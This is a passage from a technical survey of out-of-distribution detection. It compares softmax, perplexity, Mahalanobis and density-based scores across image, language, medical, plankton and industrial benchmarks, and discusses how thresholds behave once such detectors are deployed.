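They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. ID values follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and OOD values one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the ID data gives the highest scores to values near 0, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A very poor model, centred far below all the data, gives higher scores to smaller values, and its AUROC is 92.1%. The poor model does better because it flags only large values, which is where the OOD data lie. The perfect model also flags values far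 below 0, which are nearly always ID.

The same conflict appears with real networks. The Mahalanobis detector is equivalent to a density model with one Gaussian per class. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one, the model got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD even as its fit to the ID activations of a ResNet-50 got worse. They also scored images with a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist plants but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports that a model that learns images together with their labels still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10.

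Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that a likelihood ratio is the principled test and not just a repair for bad density models, although whoever uses it must still supply the second density.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, share Li and colleagues' concern that uncertainty about the label cannot show whether an input belongs to the training domain. Their own proposal, however, is to model the density after all and multiply it by the class probability:

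$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

In their test, four fifths of the images came from CIFAR-10 and the rest were SVHN house numbers. Weighting the class probabilities by the true input density made it much easier to reject the images that the classifier would get wrong. This shows how much a perfect density model would help, but not that one can be built. They acknowledge that the true density is unknown in practice and that densities can't be estimated accurately for complex data such as images and text.

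Both papers reject another popular remedy, training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Aldomà and colleagues point out that with $M$ networks the mutual information, the usual measure of this disagreement, cannot exceed $\log M$, or 1.61 for five networks, so very strange inputs may score no higher than mildly strange ones. Their measurements are more persuasive, since a ceiling alone does not make ID and OOD inputs overlap. Five networks did not disagree systematically more on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images, and rejecting images by disagreement worked worse than rejecting them by MSP.

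Li and colleagues argue that disagreement fades as ID examples accumulate, because fewer networks remain plausible, even though new classes are as likely to turn up as before. In their experiment, which kept a range of plausible weights only for the last layer, detection got worse with more training data and approached the performance of a single network. The argument is less certain when weights vary throughout the network. Two large networks can agree on every ID image and still differ on dogs, so some disagreement could remain however much ID data there is.

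### Softmax scores in language models

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on text like its training data. They report that the softmax-type scores accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI, which is based on image captions, and over 92% from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia. Their appendix gives lower QNLI figures, between 83% and 88%.

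Guessing would also give an acceptance rate of 95%. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so by the usual convention it is a covariate shift, which a detector should accept. The model's confidence may have been justified for many of these sentences. The result shows that the scores do not separate one source of text from another, which is a different failure from missing a new class.

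Models that write text have no single class probability. They choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each from a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, took perplexity as the natural counterpart of MSP. For an output $y$ of $L$ tokens, written in response to an input $x$, it is

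$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If the model gives each chosen token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. High perplexity should indicate an unfamiliar input.

The summarization model PEGASUS was fine-tuned on BBC news and then given articles and conversations from other sources. For some CNN articles, it produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity should be higher on unfamiliar articles if it is to identify them, but it was lower on average for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles.

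Their own score averages the model's internal vectors for the output into one vector $w$ and compares two Mahalanobis distances:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(w) = (w-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu) - (w-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(w-\mu_0).$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ come from BBC summaries, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ from the model's summaries of a broad sample of web pages. Up to constants, this is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that uses the web sample to represent unfamiliar text.

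Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated the summarization test in *AP-OOD* with a score that weights the token vectors instead of averaging them, because averaging can hide a few unusual tokens. The version of the score shown here uses no web pages. All figures are AUROCs.

| OOD texts | Perplexity, Ren and colleagues | RMD | Perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
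| CNN and Daily Mail | 42.4% | 95.8% | 41.7% | 93.5% |
| Newsroom (38 publishers) | 66.5% | 96.2% | 52.9% | 94.4% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 99.8% | 82.6% | 98.7% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.8% | 77.9% | 98.9% |

For English-to-French translation, Hofmann and colleagues found perplexity competitive, with an average AUROC of 72.3% against 77.4% for AP-OOD. They attribute this to a sentence having few good translations, while an article has many good summaries. A summarizer that assigns similar probabilities to four equally good words has high perplexity even on familiar text.

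This explanation is incomplete, because Ren and colleagues had found that perplexity worked poorly in translation too. On texts about information technology, its AUROC was 34.3% in their test and 91.3% in the later one, though both tests used the same type of network and the same training corpus. The two groups trained their models differently, and the results seem to depend heavily on such details.

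A model trained on BBC articles can often summarize text from another news source, so refusing every unfamiliar text would reject many that the model could handle. Ren and colleagues tried to predict which outputs would be good, a task they call selective generation. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the workers' ratings.

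| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, adding their percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Within the BBC articles, RMD was almost no use for judging summary quality, while perplexity was of some use. On the chat dialogues alone, perplexity's figure dropped to 0.068. The combination of the two did well in both columns, much as combining MSP with a second score did for images. When the researchers withheld summaries in order, starting with the worst combined scores, those of Reddit stories and dialogues went first. Nearly all the BBC and CNN summaries remained until the researchers had withheld about 30% of the total.

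There is less evidence on current large language models. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that their method also works on Pythia-160M, which has the same general design as today's chatbots but only 160 million parameters. They say going further is hard because developers keep the training data secret, the data covers so much that OOD examples are hard to find, and training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution counts as "in". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that avoid some of these problems by fine-tuning a large model on one narrow task. One method compares the likelihood of a text before and after fine-tuning, so the original model supplies the second density in the ratio.

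### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, draw a different conclusion from the mismatch between uncertainty and unfamiliarity. Like Jaeger and colleagues, they argue that the aim should be to reject the model's errors, wherever the input comes from. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right,

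$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, and they call the task of rejecting everything else out-of-model-scope detection.

To test whether OOD detection is an adequate substitute, they used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD sets and two networks. On the sets with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the experiments, because it accepted every misclassified ID image. It did worse on altered images of known classes and on adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers. For example, brightening CIFAR-10 images lowered one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

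The 7% depends on how many OOD images are in the test. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of ID images. With 10,000 ID and 10,000 new-class images, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect OOD detector misses the 500 on ID images, or 4.8%. When new-class images are rarer, ID images account for a larger share of the errors. With only 100 new-class images, the detector misses the same 500 errors out of 600, or 83%.

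Guérin and colleagues also compared six detectors under both definitions and found that the rankings differed. They recommend leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a detector, since the model doesn't handle those images well. For a detector that draws boxes around the activations of each class, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in false alarms.

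If a detector is judged by whether it catches errors, some of the failures that Li and colleagues describe matter less. Flagging an ambiguous photograph is useful if the predicted label is wrong. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when a network is trained on partly wrong labels, the scores of some ID images that it misclassifies with low confidence overlap with those of OOD images. This overlap is bad for OOD detection but harmless to an operator who wants to reject both. The dog that the network confidently calls a truck is a problem whether the detector is judged on OOD inputs or on errors, because the score does not reveal the mistake.

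The new definition still requires someone to choose the images on which to count errors, and the 4.8% and 83% above come from the same classifier and detector. Engineers nevertheless use the definition. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopted it to study how to set thresholds, partly to avoid arguments over what counts as OOD, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to camera-based systems that help aircraft land.

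## What a threshold does in medicine, biology and other field use

In the field, a detector's usefulness depends on what is done with the inputs it flags. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk-controlled image classification, considers passing a doubtful image to a person or a slower model. For steel inspection, Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, want the system to log unfamiliar faults so that engineers can examine them and update the classifier. A self-driving car can't wait for human review, so it would have to rely on another sensor, slow down or stop. Deployed vision models accept confident predictions automatically, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, so confident mistakes go unnoticed without some such step.

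How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. A doctor can take a second look at a skin photograph in a minute, but a car that brakes unnecessarily on a motorway may cause an accident.

### One right alarm in a hundred

Suppose a classifier processes a million images, 1,000 of them out-of-distribution (OOD), and the threshold accepts 95% of the in-distribution (ID) ones. The detector is ODIN in one of its hard cases, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where it accepts 47.2% of OOD images. It therefore catches 528 of the 1,000 and misses 472. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 ID images, which makes 49,950 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

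$$\frac{528}{528+49{,}950} \approx 1.0\%.$$

Checking the alarms at half a minute each would take about 420 hours, or 48 minutes for every OOD image found. With the same number of false alarms, maximum softmax probability (MSP) would detect 429 OOD images, 99 fewer than ODIN.

A better detector would not solve this at the same threshold. Even if it caught all 1,000 OOD images, less than 2% of its alarms would be correct, because the threshold would still flag 5% of ID images. For half of ODIN's alarms to be correct while it still caught 528 OOD images, it could flag only about 0.05% of ID images. FPR95 does not measure how many OOD images ODIN would catch at such a strict threshold.

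The same detector looks very different when OOD images are common:

| OOD images per million | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 49,995 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 528 | 49,950 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 5,280 | 49,500 | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 52,800 | 45,000 | 54% |

With 1,000 OOD images per million, a 1% hit rate is acceptable if catching one OOD image is worth more than about 96 checks. That may be true for an unknown disease but not for a stray photograph. Some of the false alarms will also reveal mislabelled images.

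### New diseases, species and faults

In an early test on medical images, ODIN did worse than MSP on two of three OOD sets. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, trained a DenseNet on images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. They left out the two diagnoses with the fewest images, dermatofibroma (a benign lump) and vascular lesions, and used these as OOD. MSP detected them with AUROCs of 80.9% and 73.2%, and ODIN with 72.3% and 65.3%. On photographs from another collection, taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones, the two methods scored almost the same, at 74.4% and 74.5%.

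The researchers tuned ODIN for each test on the OOD images from the other test, so it had no unfair advantage. For the camera photographs, this gave a temperature of 10 and no perturbation, which is close to MSP. For the unseen diseases, it gave a temperature of 5 and a perturbation step of 0.0002. Kim and colleagues suggest that the perturbation blurred the features that distinguish one disease from another. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, that step is a twentieth of one brightness level, so the temperature may have done as much harm.

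Their own method searches each layer of the network for the group of activations that deviates most from those of familiar images. With a deliberately large perturbation, it reached 91.0% on the camera photographs but only 47.6% and 40.4% on the unseen diseases, worse than guessing. A clinic that had tested the method only on images from other cameras would have missed this failure.

Monitoring plankton is useful partly because jellyfish can clog the cooling systems of power stations that draw in seawater. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) divided images from Daya Bay, near Shenzhen, into 54 known classes, 26 classes of less important plankton, and 12 classes of bubbles, particles and other debris. It added seven standard image collections unrelated to the sea and tested 22 detectors. ViM, which uses the network's activations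 as well as its logits, did best overall, and the two baselines were nearly tied on the cases that matter most. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

| OOD images | AUROC: MSP | ODIN | ViM | FPR95: MSP | ODIN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other plankton | 94.4% | 94.2% | 96.3% | 35.3% | 32.3% | 23.1% |
| Bubbles and particles | 93.5% | 92.7% | 97.6% | 37.3% | 35.5% | 13.8% |
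| Unrelated pictures | 87.6% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 47.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |

ODIN's only large gain is on unrelated pictures of a kind that an underwater camera would never take. The comparison is also inexact, because Han and colleagues report each method on the network that suited it best and ran ODIN on only three of their nine networks, given how much computation and memory it needs.

In this application, the in-distribution images are the rare ones. Han and colleagues note that valuable plankton images are scarce and that most of what the camera records is noise. If 9,000 of every 10,000 images show bubbles and particles and the rest show known plankton, ODIN at the 95% threshold accepts 950 plankton images and about 3,190 images of debris, so 77% of the accepted images are debris. With ViM the share is still 57%. Wrongly rejecting 50 plankton images hardly matters here, but a biologist who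 counts the accepted images will overcount the plankton.

ODIN did better in steel inspection. Sergin and colleagues trained networks on images of defects in hot-rolled steel, each time leaving out one type of defect as the new fault. MSP's AUROC was above 90% for a type that looks quite unlike the others, about 80% for two more, and about 70% for a type with only 18 images. ODIN improved on MSP for every type except the one with 18 images. So ODIN can help with new classes in a familiar setting, although this evidence is limited to four defect types from one process.

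Chest X-rays were much harder for both MSP and ODIN. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* reports AUROCs of 52.85% for MSP and 46.69% for ODIN on COVID-19 datasets, close to the 50% expected from chance. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* examined the related task of catching mistakes on familiar kinds of medical image. It compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, and none of the advanced ones consistently beat the softmax baseline.

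### Cars among apple leaves

A detector can fail to flag a picture of a car even when the classifier has only seen leaves, though one would expect this to be easy. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained an 18-layer residual network to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. Its balanced accuracy was 93.4%, but MSP had an AUROC of 48.2% on photographs of cars, 41.5% on flowers and 77.5% on textures. The FPR95 was 100% for cars and flowers. Shah does not state which class counts as positive, but at 100% the detector is useless either way.

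(Elsewhere in the paper, the AUROC for flowers is 58%. That is roughly what 41.5% becomes if the score is read in the opposite direction, so one of the two figures may contain a sign error. Neither is good.)

The network's activations still contained some of the information needed to detect the flowers. Scoring each image by how far its activations lay from those of the nearest training images gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers. Shah also replaced the softmax with five yes-or-no outputs, one per class, so that all five could be low at once. This raised the AUROC to 75.1% on cars and 79.4% on flowers without any OOD training data. Fine-tuning with an energy-based loss on 1,600 outlier photographs raised it above 93% on all three sets, while balanced accuracy fell by about one point.

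Shah did not test ODIN. The test sets leave out the leaves of other crops, which Shah lists among the inputs that such a system will receive in practice. These leaves are probably harder to detect than cars.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, offer an explanation for failures of this kind. They studied classifiers trained on a single narrow domain, such as tissue slides or satellite images, where all the images share a sensor or style. When every training image shows an apple leaf, the features common to all leaves don't help a network tell rust from scab. Training therefore doesn't encourage the network to represent those features, which leaves it little basis for detecting that a picture of a car is out of distribution.

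A simple linear model makes the argument precise. Write an input as $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is everything else about the picture. The network computes activations $z = Ax$ and trains with the usual penalty on large weights. Any weight spent on representing $s$ adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best $A$ ignores every direction at right angles to $a$. If a foreign image differs from a familiar one by a shift $\delta$ in such a direction, then

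$$A(x+\delta) = Ax,$$

and no score computed from the activations can tell the two images apart.

Real networks come close to this. Yang and colleagues measured the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. It was about 5 for a colon tissue classifier with six known classes, although the network's last layer has 2,048 activations. The effective number was close to the class count in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were rocks and household waste, which vary more within each class.

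They then tested detectors on images from other domains and on classes held out from the same domain. Except in the last row, the table gives averages over the eight datasets for a ResNet-50. FPR95 here follows OpenOOD's convention, so it is the share of ID images flagged as OOD.

| Detector | FPR95, other domains | FPR95, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| Energy score | 52.7% | 73.9% |
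| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| Mahalanobis, after training guided by DINOv2 | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Mahalanobis on DINOv2 alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The guided training also makes the classifier predict DINOv2's representation of each image, excluding the information that separates the classes. DINOv2 learned from a much broader range of images, and predicting its representation keeps some of the information that the classifier would otherwise discard.

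Mahalanobis raised only half as many false alarms as MSP on other domains, although Yang and colleagues argue that the collapse defeats distance-based detectors as well as softmax scores. Their theorem assumes that OOD images, like ID images, leave almost no trace outside the directions that separate the classes, but in their own measurements OOD images left a larger trace there than ID images in 38 of 40 splits of the data. The collapse is therefore incomplete, and a detector that also measures this trace can still use it. This would also fit the plankton results, where Mahalanobis and ViM were almost perfect on unrelated pictures and MSP was not.

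DINOv2 on its own separates other domains almost perfectly but does worse than MSP on held-out classes, because it has not learned to distinguish one kind of tissue from another. An operator could use it to screen out images from other domains, but nothing in the table works well for new classes. If 1,000 of a million images came from new classes, MSP would have to flag about 729,000 ordinary images to catch 950 of the new-class images. Yang and colleagues, who did not test ODIN, call this problem largely unsolved.

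Shin and Kim describe a similar weakness in MSP, which barely changes when the activations move slightly at right angles to the direction in which confidence rises fastest. Their method also checks whether the activations that have little effect on the classifier's confidence are typical of the predicted class. With all settings chosen on ID data, it matched or improved the ranking of right and wrong answers in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data.

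### Verdicts that depend on the reference sample

Many detectors compare an input with a reference sample of ID data, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much. They drew 200 new samples at random from the original one, allowing repeats and keeping the number of images per class fixed. For each input $x$, they recorded the standard deviation $T(x)$ of its score over the 200 samples, which they call verdict instability. (This $T$ has nothing to do with temperature.) If the scores vary in a roughly bell-shaped way, the probability that the verdict flips is about

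$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|s(x)-t|}{T(x)}\right),$$

where $t$ is the threshold and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An input that scores 10.2 against a threshold of 10 has a 16% chance of flipping if its instability is 0.2, and practically none if its instability is 0.05.

Their detector is mainly the distance between an input's activations and the nearest class average, with an extra penalty that is zero for most inputs. Leaving the penalty aside,

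$$T(x) \approx \frac{\sigma_c(x)}{\sqrt{n_c}},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of reference images in the nearest class $c$, and $\sigma_c(x)$ is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. Halving the instability therefore takes four times as many images. In a collection of skin lesions, the rarest class had 80 reference images and the commonest had 4,693. For the same spread, verdicts near the rare class are 7.7 times as unstable.

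Lee and Kang found that for 9 of 11 common scores, the verdicts on more suspicious images tended to be slightly more stable. An operator who sends the most suspicious images to a person is therefore not necessarily sending the least stable verdicts. With ODIN at its published settings, $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0014$, the rank correlation between suspicion and instability was −0.179 on CIFAR-100 and −0.087 on ImageNet, compared with −0.184 and −0.074 for MSP. Without the perturbation, ODIN's correlations were stronger, at −0.273 and −0.221.

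Lee and Kang resampled only their distance detector and compared ODIN's scores with that detector's instability, so these figures do not show how stable ODIN's own verdicts are. A stable verdict can also be consistently wrong. Lee and Kang conclude that referring images by such a score is worse than referring them at random. The differences are modest, however. After referral by MSP, the remaining verdicts were 2.3% less stable than after random referral on CIFAR-100, but 6.8% more stable on the skin lesions, where the classes are very unequal in size.

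ODIN does depend on a sample through its threshold. If an operator sets the threshold to flag 5% of $n$ ID images, the true false-alarm rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{n}},$$

or 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 images. In the million-image example, this amounts to roughly 6,900 false alarms more or fewer, depending only on which 1,000 images the operator happened to use. ODIN caught 528 OOD images in total.

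### Thresholds that go stale

A threshold keeps its intended false alarm rate only while ID images score as they did when it was set. If ID scores follow a bell curve, a drop in their mean of just over a third of a standard deviation doubles the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. A dirty lens might cause such a drop. In the million-image example, alarms would rise from about 50,000 to 100,000, but the operator could not tell from the count alone whether the lens or a new class had caused the increase.

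A threshold that adjusts automatically to always flag 5% of recent images would hide the problem. If a new species becomes common in the bay, its images take up part of the 5%, and the threshold drops until the detector accepts many of them.

Hospitals could instead set the threshold on cases where the model is known to have failed. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* studied a deployed model that outlines the liver in CT scans, using clinical data from 73 sites in eight countries. It found this approach hard to sustain. Good models rarely fail, so finding enough failures by hand takes a long time, and the search may have to start again when the model is updated.

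*ShiftGuard* directly limits the error rate among accepted images. It uses labelled calibration images to compute an upper bound on the true error rate for each candidate rule, with a correction for having tried 315 rules. For 95% confidence across all 315, a rule must accept at least 171 calibration images without a mistake before the bound falls to 5%. A calibration set of 250 images, one of the sizes in the study, therefore leaves little room for errors. The bound also assumes that later images come from the same source as the calibration images, and *ShiftGuard* was tested only on clean ID data, with no distribution shift.

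There is some evidence that thresholds can transfer. Kalita and Singh built an alarm for shifted data, chose its threshold on some kinds of image corruption and tested it on others. The alarm's balanced accuracy was 94% with MSP as the score and 72% with their own consistency score. However, the shifts were all corruptions of known classes. Corruption tends to lower a classifier's confidence, but a new disease may not.

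### Refusing an image or learning to handle it

An alarm can also correctly detect a change that does no harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, distinguishes between changes that a statistical test can detect, changes that affect the information the classifier uses, and changes that make its results worse. A new scanner may measurably alter every image without affecting any diagnosis, so a hospital that treats every detectable change as harmful gets needless alarms. The classifier may also be failing on one group of patients while its overall outputs barely change, so stable outputs don't prove that it is safe.

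Refusing an image is most justified when it shows a new class. If it shows a known disease photographed with a different camera, a diagnosis is better than a refusal. Kim and colleagues' camera photographs include both cases. They cover 198 skin diseases, many of which were not in the classifier's training data, so a flagged photograph could show a new disease that was correctly detected or a known one that should have been diagnosed.

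A detector may wrongly refuse patients with dark skin more often than patients with light skin. Kim and colleagues' training images contained very few people with dark skin, and in most of their comparisons the detectors separated OOD images from familiar ones better when the skin was dark. On vascular lesions, ODIN's AUROC was 64.0% for light skin and 89.4% for dark skin, though the second figure comes from only nine images and is very uncertain. If the detectors are reacting to the skin and not to the disease, they will also flag ordinary, treatable conditions more often in dark-skinned patients. Kim and colleagues divided only the OOD images by skin tone, so their results cannot show whether this happens. If it does, the remedy is to train on more images of dark skin, since moving the threshold to reduce these false alarms would make the detectors miss more diseases.

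Training can sometimes teach a classifier to accept valid images that look worse than usual. Shah describes one such method, SCONE, which adds degraded images of known classes to the training data. Shah could not test it on the apple leaves because the ordinary training already distorted the images so heavily that any further distortion made the leaves unrecognizable.

Refusal can also be temporary. In Sergin and colleagues' plan for steel inspection, engineers examine the logged faults and use them to update the classifier, so a new fault eventually becomes a known one. How soon this happens depends on the share of alarms that are correct. If that share is 1%, the engineers will have to look through about 1,900 flagged images to collect 20 examples of new faults.
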